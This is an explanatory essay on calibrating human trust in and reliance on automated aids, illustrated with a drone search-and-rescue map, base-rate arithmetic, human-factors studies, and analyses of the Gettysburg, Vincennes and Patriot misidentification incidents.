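A warning on the map that the detector misses 6 in 10 people under thick trees helps only if it changes what the rescuers do. They might believe the warning and still cross the wood off their list because they are tired. Or they might distrust the whole map, including the open ground, where the detector works well. In both cases, their reliance on the map doesn't match its reliability in that place, which is a failure of trust calibration.

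### Why people rely on things they don't trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as walking to a marker or leaving an unmarked wood unsearched. People can rely on a machine too much, like the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They can also rely on it too little, like the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

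Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A rescuer who trusts a machine-provided map may be too busy to open it, and one who distrusts it may follow it anyway because night is falling and she can't search the slope alone.

How much people rely on a machine also depends on how good they think they are at the task. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 35 people classified ships without AI help, then answered true-or-false questions about what had happened. They got between 57% and 67% right, where guessing would give 50%, and were overconfident on average. An overconfident person could judge a machine's accuracy perfectly and still reject its advice too often.

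Questionnaires can even be misleading about who will catch a machine's failures. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

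A person's average level of trust can be about right and still be useless for deciding what to do next. Lee and See therefore distinguish several ways in which trust can fail to match a machine's abilities:

| Property of trust | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Calibration | She expects the detector to find nearly everyone, and it finds 70% |
| Resolution | The detector is far worse under trees, but she trusts it only slightly less there |
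| Functional specificity | She trusts the drone's heat camera and ordinary camera equally, though one is much better |
| Temporal specificity | Fog comes in at three o'clock, and she trusts the map as much as she did at noon |

### Scoring the two kinds of mistake

In a hypothetical exercise, four rescuers each look at 100 photographs, some of which contain a walker. For each photograph, they decide whether there is a walker, see the software's answer, and then give a final answer. All four give the same first answers. On 65 photographs, the first answer and the software's are both right, and on 5 both are wrong. Only the software is right on 20, and only the rescuers are right on 10. The rescuers never change a first answer that matches the software's, but they handle the 30 disagreements differently.

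| What the rescuer does | Final answers right | Switches when the software is right | Holds firm when the software is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 85 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Never follows it | 75 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Follows it sometimes | 85 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| Follows it more selectively | 91 | 18 of 20 | 8 of 10 |

The first and third rescuers are equally accurate, but the first needs training in keeping a correct answer when the software contradicts it, while the third mostly needs training in giving up a wrong one.

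The last two columns are standard measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives their formulas. Relative AI reliance is the number of times people rightly switched to the AI's answer, divided by the number of chances they had to do so. A low score shows under-reliance on the AI. Relative self-reliance is the same ratio for rightly keeping their own answer, and a low score there shows over-reliance.

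An older method counts every acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance. That would include the 5 photographs on which the rescuer and the software were both wrong from the start, even though the software's answer changed nothing in those cases. The newer measures exclude them, so they rely on fewer cases. The rescuer had only ten chances to keep a correct answer when the software was wrong, so one different decision would move the score by 10 percentage points.

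*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that scored appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Thirteen measured over-reliance by name, and only eight measured under-reliance. Many also asked participants how much they trusted the AI or how confident they felt, but the review concludes that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

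Twenty of the 22 experiments used a procedure like the one above, in which people answer before they see the advice. Users of a shared map rarely answer first, because the markers are already there when they open it. Answering first probably makes people less likely to follow the machine blindly, so these experiments may underestimate how much map users over-rely on the markers. Twenty of the experiments also used novices, who may rely on a machine differently from a trained rescue team.

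### A mark and a blank deserve different trust

Suppose the map divides the hillside into 10,000 cells, and 2% of them contain a person. The detector marks 90% of the cells that contain a person and 5% of the empty ones.

| | Person | Empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked** | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| **Unmarked** | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 marked cells, 180 (about 27%) contain a person. Of the 9,330 unmarked cells, 9,310 (about 99.8%) are empty. Although the detector rarely marks an empty cell, most marks are false because there are far more empty cells than occupied ones.

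The detector classifies 94.9% of all cells correctly, but this figure does not measure how reliable the marks or the blanks are. A detector that never marked anything would classify 98% of cells correctly and find nobody. Telling the rescuers that the map is "95% accurate" would lead them to trust the marks far too much.

The right amount of trust also depends on how common people are in the area. If b is the share of cells that contain a person, then

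P(person | mark) = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.05(1 − b))

| Cells with a person | A mark is right | An unmarked cell holds a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.5% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

The detector is the same in every row. A rescuer who learned to trust its marks near a crowded campsite would trust them too much on an empty moor. One who learned on the moor to trust the absence of a mark would be too quick to rule out a wood where someone has probably taken shelter.

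Teams also need to learn how far to trust reports from people. Schulze and colleagues asked participants to classify each ship as friendly, uncertain or suspect. Depending on the scenario, participants were right 90% to 96% of the time when they called a ship suspect, but 74% to 83% of the time when they called one friendly, because they tended to choose the less threatening label when in doubt. A commander who trusted both labels equally would worry too little about ships labeled friendly.

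### When a mark is worth acting on

A source that is usually wrong can still be worth following. Checking a cell makes sense if the chance that it contains a person, multiplied by how long skipping it would delay that person's rescue, is greater than the time the check takes. If a check takes 20 minutes and skipping an occupied cell delays a rescue by five hours (300 minutes), the break-even chance is 20/300, or about 7%. The rescuers should check marked cells, although nearly three in four will be empty, and leave unmarked ones until later.

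If sending the only stretcher party would occupy it for two hours, the break-even chance is 120/300, or 40%. A mark alone isn't enough to justify that trip, so somebody should look through binoculars first.

Other evidence can outweigh the absence of a mark. Suppose a rescuer hears a faint shout from an unmarked cell, and such a sound is 50 times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. The odds that someone is there rise from 20:9,310 to 1,000:9,310, or a chance of about 10%, which is above the 7% needed for a check. The team also can't permanently rule out the unmarked cells, because they hold 20 people, a tenth of everyone on the hillside.

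### Telling people how reliable the source is

Costs also provide a way to measure reliance, which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used in experiments with a combat identification aid. A soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a device on a friendly soldier's helmet sends a reply. A reply indicates a friend, but silence could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose device has failed. The soldier can therefore trust a reply much more than silence, as with the marks and blanks on the rescuers' map.

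*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes the project for Canada's defence research agency. The researchers recorded how often participants shot at enemies and at friends, and used these two rates to work out how ready each participant was to shoot. They could also calculate how ready an ideal participant would have been, given the proportion of enemies and the payoff for each outcome. The gap between the two showed whether participants relied on the aid too much or too little.

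Participants were bad at estimating the aid's reliability from experience. When the researchers told them its true reliability, they trusted it and relied on it appropriately. In a second experiment, changing how the aid was activated and how it gave feedback altered participants' trust but generally not their reliance, which is another reason not to infer one from the other.

A third experiment compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was part of the identification signal than when it appeared separately. They were also better at telling friends from enemies when a graphic dimmed and broke up as the signal became less reliable. On the rescuers' map, the equivalent would be a marker that fades rather than a percentage in a side panel.

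A single reliability figure can't show which cases to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a continually updated confidence display. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the network's overall reliability, and half saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely.

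Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) also found that a confidence score for each case improved trust calibration. Yet Raees and Papangelis, based on one study, list showing an AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. The results may differ because a low score helps only if the person has a better alternative. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could feel how the aircraft was behaving and try the other response. A rescuer who sees "60%" on a marker can check with her binoculars in clear weather, but in fog she will probably walk to the marker whether it shows 60% or 90%.

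Layout matters on a shared map too. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) describes a simulated battle on a tactical map where software had identified the targets, though some of the identifications were uncertain. One version of the map printed the probabilities in a label beside each target, and the other showed them only when users moved the pointer over a dot. Users had higher situation awareness with the labels because they didn't have to look for the numbers. The study had few participants and compared only two designs. To keep a map with 670 marks readable, the rescuers could have the software print a label only where the probability is close to the level at which their decision would change.

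### When the machine's confidence is wrong

A confidence value is accurate if, among all the marks labelled 80%, about 80% are people. The values can be inaccurate even when the detector works as designed, because a mark is less likely to be right where people are rarer. Suppose developers test a detector on photographs, half of which contain a person, and 95% of its marks are right. The software therefore prints "95%" beside each mark. On a hillside where only 2% of cells contain a person, about 28% of the marks would be right. If a trip is worthwhile only when the chance of finding someone is at least 40%, rescuers who trusted the label would send the stretcher party to every mark, and nearly three trips in four would be wasted.

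The error is simple to correct. The detector marks occupied cells 18 times as often as empty ones (90% divided by 5%), so a mark multiplies the odds of a person by 18 wherever the drone flies. The starting odds have to come from the current search. Here they are 2 to 98, so a mark raises them to 36 to 98, or a 27% chance that someone is there. The software could prompt base camp for the approximate number of missing people and the size of the search area, instead of treating the hillside as if it resembled the test photographs.

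A false confidence figure probably does the most harm to people who use confidence displays well. Wang and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour appropriately when they learned the aid's true reliability, and they would presumably have followed a false figure just as willingly. Hiding the confidence figure would remove that risk, but also the benefit the pilots got.

A team can quickly discover that marks are less reliable than stated if someone counts how many are wrong. If each mark had a 95% chance of being right and errors were independent, three empty cells in a row would occur about once in 8,000 times. If the chance were 27%, this would happen more than a third of the time. After three wasted trips, the rescuers therefore have good reason to ignore the stated 95%.

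Software can also track a model's errors. Schulze and colleagues are developing an aid in which a second model looks for patterns in the first model's errors and predicts how reliable it will be in each kind of situation. Their 2026 experiment only collected results from people working without the aid, so whether its estimates improve trust calibration remains to be tested. The second model will need examples of the relevant failures, and it could be wrong in an unfamiliar situation for the same reason as the first.

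### Making people stop and think

Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept a system's answer, for example by making them wait or give their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis count it among the few measures that improved appropriate reliance, citing work by Buçinca and colleagues. Second opinions also helped, but explanations that listed important features or showed similar examples did not.

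Prompts take time and effort. A 30-second pause before each of the 670 marks would add more than five and a half hours to the search. People also weigh mental effort against the expected gain, and Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth a lot to them. Prompts would therefore suit decisions such as sending the stretcher party, where people are willing to think and a mistake would waste two hours. If prompts appeared before every routine check, people would soon tap through them. A prompt attached to a marker also doesn't help with blanks, as Skitka found with the word "Verify".

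The system could instead save its prompts for people who seem to need them. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada point out that many researchers have studied how to keep people continuously informed, but few have studied how to detect badly calibrated trust. Their method looks for signs of it in a person's behaviour and then prompts that person to reconsider. In an experiment published in 2020, every type of prompt they tried improved calibration compared with no prompt. On the hillside, the software might react when a rescuer has skipped five marks in a row that were worth checking. This requires a good estimate of when the machine is the better choice, so if the machine's confidence estimates were too high, the prompts would go to the wrong people.

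### How one bad instrument spoils the others

After a drone's ordinary camera has wrongly led a rescuer to three tree stumps, the rescuer may stop looking at the drone's heat camera too. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, distinguishes component-specific trust from system-wide trust. When adaptive cruise control fails, a driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated functions.

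In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice gave participants two aids, one unreliable and one that was never wrong. Participants tended to treat the two as a single unit, which can lead people to trust one aid too much and the other too little. For example, if one aid is right 70% of the time and the other 100%, a person who expects each to be right 85% of the time has the correct average but is wrong about both.

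Something similar happens within a single instrument. Dixon and colleagues (2007) found that an aid that missed events changed only how far people relied on its silence, while an aid with many false alarms also changed how they responded to its alarms. On the rescuers' map, 490 false marks might make the team doubt the blank cells too and waste time searching them, though they are almost certainly empty.

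When markers from a drone's ordinary camera turn out to be wrong, it is sometimes reasonable for a rescuer to distrust those from its heat camera too. If the drone's satellite positioning is off by 50 m, both cameras' markers will be in the wrong place, but if the software confuses stumps with people in ordinary photographs, the heat camera may be fine. The rescuer can't tell the cause from the marker alone, so the map should show which sensor produced each marker, and whoever reports a failure should say what seems to have caused it.

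### What teammates tell each other

People often form an opinion of a machine before they have used it. Lee and See describe how reputation and gossip shape people's trust in strangers, and the same can happen with machines. Gossip is more useful when the listener can compare the speaker's situation with her own. A rescuer on open grass learns more from "The drone marked three stumps in the burnt wood" than from "The drone's useless today," because she can see where the drone failed and that the warning may not apply to her.

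Gossip can be double-counted, just as sensor reports can. If the drone sends one rescuer to a stump and three colleagues repeat the story over the radio, a fourth may think that the drone has failed four times. She could catch the repetition by asking where and when each failure happened, just as the source and time on a marker reveal a copied sighting.

A machine's wording can influence how much people trust it. Lee and See cite research in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant people, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. The phrasing doesn't improve the advice, and a language-model teammate can produce either style on request, so its tone is poor evidence of its reliability. Riedl and colleagues found that people pick up an assistant's words even when they distrust it.

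Aiming simply for more trust is risky. *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams*, a survey about imaginary teams, found that people who felt more positive about an AI teammate also expected better shared understanding with it, and it recommends fostering attitudes such as trust. But the participants had no real teammate that could be wrong. A team that likes its AI more will probably follow both its good and bad advice more often, and only separate scores for over-reliance and under-reliance would show which increase was larger.

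### Why experience teaches slowly

When failures are rare, a long run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a machine fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n is about 3/p. A team therefore needs about 300 checked cases without a failure to be reasonably sure that the failure rate is under 1%.

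Those cases also have to be checked, and searchers check marked cells much more often than unmarked ones. If the rescuers visit all 670 marked cells, they will learn within minutes of reaching each one whether the mark was right, and 490 of the marks will be false. They won't find the 20 people in unmarked cells until much later, if at all. Their experience will then suggest that marks are useless and that unmarked cells are always empty. They could easily start skipping marks that are worth checking and ruling out woods that still need a search.

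Checking unmarked cells at random would hardly help, because even a sample of 100 has about an 81% chance of containing nobody. Distrust can also persist after the marks improve, because a rescuer who has stopped visiting marked cells won't notice the change.

People can learn how far to trust a machine more quickly if they know more than its record. Lee and See describe three kinds of information that support trust: how the machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A rescuer who knows that a drone's person detector was designed for daylight has a reason to doubt it at dusk, before it has missed anyone. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile, so a rescuer who knows only the drone's record may stop relying on the drone after one bad afternoon.

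Teams can also create the rare cases on purpose. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes testing whether people rely too much on AI, and suggests that organisations could artificially vary whether the AI's advice is better or worse than a person's own answer. In a rescue exercise, the organisers could hide volunteers in cells that the map leaves blank, drop a glove nearby as a clue, and count how many rescuers investigate. To test for under-reliance, they could put volunteers in marked cells after a series of false marks and count how many volunteers the rescuers walk past. In both tests, everyone would learn where the volunteers were by the end of the afternoon.

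Such an exercise contains far more misses than a real search, so the rescuers could learn to distrust blanks everywhere unless the organisers tell them the detector's actual miss rates at the end.

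## Three friendly-fire cases

When a rescue exercise ends, the organisers can tell everyone where the volunteers were hiding. After a real shootdown, investigators have to work out from recordings and interviews what each person saw and believed. US investigators have published at least part of that work for three cases. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot missile batteries shot down an American and a British fighter in 2003. (The airliner wasn't on the American side, so the Vincennes case isn't strictly friendly fire, but its crew also fired at an aircraft that was no threat.)

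All three cases involve identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship or battery sends a radio signal, and equipment on the aircraft replies with a code. As with the soldiers' combat identification aid, a reply is more trustworthy than silence.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. As the jets came back to land, the cruiser fired at two of them about a minute apart. Both crew members of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit and survived. The second missile missed by one or two plane lengths. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

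The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how several sources of information were failing at once:

- Link 16, which should have shown the jets' own reports of their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.
- IFF was failing intermittently. It sometimes displayed old data or didn't match its replies to the tracks that the ships shared.
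- The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The early-warning aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar.

The people on watch didn't know IFF wasn't working. According to The Washington Times (2025), the shift had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators saw them as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown they were friendly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew also believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. They then mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile.

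An invented example shows how much it could matter that the operators didn't know about the fault. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 contacts near a carrier are friendly, and that a working IFF system gets no reply from 1% of friends and from all enemies. It would then get no reply from 109 contacts, of which 100, or 92%, would be enemies. If the system is dead, it gets no reply from any of the 1,000 contacts, and only 10% of them are enemies. An operator who doesn't know the system is dead will think a silent contact is 92% likely to be an enemy, when the actual chance is 10%. The Gettysburg's faults were intermittent, so the real error was probably smaller, but in the same direction.

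The cruiser's crew lacked reliable sensor data and also information that others in the strike group had. The air wing's plan for air defence that night had not reached every unit, and the Gettysburg hadn't taken part in planning the attack. When commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships, the cruiser's captain was surprised and called his superiors to object.

Contrary evidence reached the strike group's staff very late. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the same minute the cruiser began firing, the staff's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on an object that had previously appeared as an enemy cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or didn't hear calls to stop.

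Those five minutes probably made little difference to the first two jets. Both missiles had left the ship by 11:26, so an order would have had to come within about a minute to prevent even the second launch. The delay was more dangerous for the third jet. The published accounts don't make clear whether the cruiser's screens showed the friendly symbols when the lawyer saw them. The two groups may have had different pictures, or they may have shared one that became correct too late.

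Investigators wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it. They also found that the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. They judged his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

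U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention the faulty equipment. The training problem was real, since the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But one Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF software fault affected other ships too, and another said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting the cruiser's type of combat system. Better teamwork might have caught the error that night, but the software fault would have remained.

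### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers and large shared displays. Seven minutes after take-off, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

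Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered and reported:

| | Data tapes at launch | The ship's report after the shootdown |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Only Mode III, which any aircraft can use | Also Mode II, a military code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

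The false identification probably began with a matching error. An operator selected the airliner as it took off, which pointed the IFF equipment at the area around the airport. The equipment didn't follow the aircraft automatically, and he left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner had moved away, and a military aircraft on the ground could have replied instead. An unusual layer of air over the sea was carrying signals farther than normal that day. The operator announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and someone labeled the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens. People looking at the screens could then see the label but not the single doubtful reading it was based on.

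In the altitude error, by contrast, the ship's data were right. The four large screens couldn't show altitude in real time, so people had to read it from a small display on their own console. The captain was following the gunboats on his screen and relied on his air-warfare officer for everything else. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the petty officer who coordinated the air picture began reporting over a voice circuit that it was descending. The air-warfare officer passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. He later explained that he had worked with these people and knew them to be reliable.

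Three other crew members believed the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they might not have reached this conclusion independently. If they had heard it on the circuit, their agreement added little evidence.

Nobody knows why the petty officer got it wrong. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted information to fit. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The petty officer may have called out falling distances that listeners took for altitudes, or he may have confused the two numbers on his readout. Some of the crew had apparently remembered a true reading of 7,800 feet but placed it before the launch. The airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea.

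### People who thought it was an airliner

One officer on the Vincennes noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told the captain it was "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. Nobody seems to have followed up on the warning, and the "F-14" label stayed on the screen.

On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, two people recalled identifying the contact as a regular pilgrim flight and telling the ship's tactical officer, who didn't remember hearing it. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, also decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* reports that he thought the aircraft hadn't behaved like a combat aircraft. Carlson didn't pass on his assessment because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture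 than his own, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Aegis did give the Vincennes a better picture, but that ship's captain was acting on spoken reports that contradicted it.

The regional commander approved the engagement from another ship, on condition that the Vincennes warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he couldn't check the aircraft's altitude or identity himself. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe at first repeated the mistake to the public, saying the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing and was inside the corridor.

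The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Crowe doubted that altitude alone would have determined the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching, hadn't answered repeated warnings and could have attacked from where it was. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. He issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer, but the defence secretary later ordered it withdrawn. Fogarty judged that the captain had acted prudently on what he knew, but might not have fired if the ship's computer had been his only source.

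### Did a reassigned track number contribute?

A track number is the label people and computers use for one object on the display. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. The Sides had numbered the same aircraft 4131, and the computers then switched it to that number. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's account, the captain asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of 4474, but by then that number referred to a US Navy jet far away.

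Part of this account fits Fogarty's evidence. The tapes show that in the minute after 06:52, an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds. The track was then 110 nautical miles from the ship, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is very close to the 445 knots that the ship later wrongly reported for the airliner, which was flying at well under 400 knots.

Fogarty concluded that a "track crossover problem did not occur" on the data link. His stated reason was that no two aircraft had the airliner's number, 4131, at the same time. But that doesn't rule out someone asking about the airliner by its old number.

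The timing is a stronger objection. Track 4474 disappeared from the system about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so it was gone by about 06:53:45. The petty officer's reports of a descent began around then and continued until the launch. The distant jet could have caused an earlier wrong answer, and some crew members did remember hearing about a descent before then. But it probably can't explain the reports just before the captain fired, and it can't explain the F-14 label, which was on the screen by 06:51.

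Investigators couldn't extract from the tapes what the captain or his air-warfare officer did at their consoles, so the tapes can't show whether the captain asked the question. The public version of Fogarty's timeline contains no such exchange, but censors removed many of its entries. A reassigned number is therefore only a plausible contributor to the confusion over speed and altitude, and the Naval History and Heritage Command states the link more firmly than the evidence allows.

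### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that detects and shoots down missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, up to 40 American and 22 allied batteries protected troops from ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably succeeded each time. They also shot down two allied fighters, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that in a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the pilot bombed a Patriot radar in response.

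The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, examined these incidents. Patriot had classified one of the fighters it shot down as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The batteries were not generally assigned to shoot down aircraft, but they were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, so a misclassified friendly aircraft could become a permitted target.

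Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented this, but the military version, Mode IV, "performed very poorly". The panel wrote that the failure was not very surprising, since the same thing had happened in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The batteries also had little access to other people's information. The early-warning aircraft and Aegis ships in the region had their own radars, but the panel found that the links and software for sharing and matching tracks among all these systems were "simply not there". Commanders tended to assume that they were. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and sometimes even that was weak. Someone elsewhere may have identified the fighters correctly, but the public summary doesn't report this.

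Patriot worked largely automatically, and its operators had been trained to trust the software. This makes sense under heavy missile attack, when people have only seconds to act. In Iraq, however, there were about 41,000 allied flights and nine missile engagements. The panel estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every million, 2 of its 11 missile warnings would have been false, even though it was right in almost every observation.

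The panel recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions. That would help only if they also had a reason to doubt a particular classification, such as a track from another radar or a reliable IFF reply. According to the summary, there was often too little data to establish exactly why each failure occurred. The summary also doesn't describe what the operators saw or said, so we can't tell whether they overlooked a warning sign or never had one.

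### Comparing the three cases

| Case | Main problem with the picture | Where the contrary information was | Why it did not prevail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg | It was not common: the cruiser's crew lacked identities and plans that others had | With the aircrews and parts of the strike group | It came too late, and the crew ignored or didn't hear calls to stop |
| Vincennes | People misread or misreported it | In the ship's computer, with one officer on board and on the Sides | The captain relied on spoken reports, and the Sides kept quiet |
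| Patriot | Operators accepted a false machine classification | Possibly in other radar systems | Links were weak, and operators had learned to trust the software |

These problems overlap. The Vincennes and the Sides also failed to share a correct view, and the Patriot batteries had even less of a common picture than the Gettysburg. But the main problem in each case calls for a different remedy. The Gettysburg's operators needed a prominent warning that IFF was unreliable. On the Vincennes, the captain needed to see at a glance whether the aircraft was climbing, and Fogarty and Crowe recommended finding a way to show altitude on the large screens. The Patriot operators needed a second source to check the classification against.

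The cases also don't support a general rule that people should trust machines less. Automation bias fits the Patriot case fairly well, and the Gettysburg's crew also assumed too much of their equipment. But the captain of the Vincennes would probably have been better off trusting his ship's computer more and his colleagues less. A habit of checking spoken reports against the nearest readout would have helped there, and each check would have taken a couple of seconds.

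Hindsight makes all three mistakes look easier to avoid than they were. Investigators knew that the aircraft were harmless, so they could pick out the clues that showed it. The crews had to weigh those clues against others that pointed to an attack, and waiting could also be fatal. In 1987 an Iraqi attack had badly damaged the American frigate USS Stark, after which the Navy made clear that captains didn't have to wait to be shot at before firing. Inquiries also focus on the occasions when something went wrong. Without records of the times when crews worked with the same faults and nobody fired, we can't estimate how often a degraded picture leads to a shootdown.

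The public record is also incomplete because the full Patriot report is classified and the Navy blacked out many of the Gettysburg investigation's conclusions, including who else it disciplined. Accounts differ on basic facts, such as the time of the Gettysburg's launches. Air Force Times puts them at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, which is 2:25 a.m. in the Red Sea, while TWZ puts them shortly before 2 a.m. local time.

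None of the three cases involved a modern learning system. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify aircraft types, so people had to make that judgement on the Vincennes. Patriot's software did classify objects, but it predates today's neural networks. The communication failures could happen just as easily with a newer detector, since a rescuer can also keep quiet because she assumes the drone's operator has a better view. The technical faults are a less reliable guide to newer systems. Engineers can trace an IFF fault to particular code and correct it on every ship, but a learned detector that misses people curled up on snow may have no faulty line of code.
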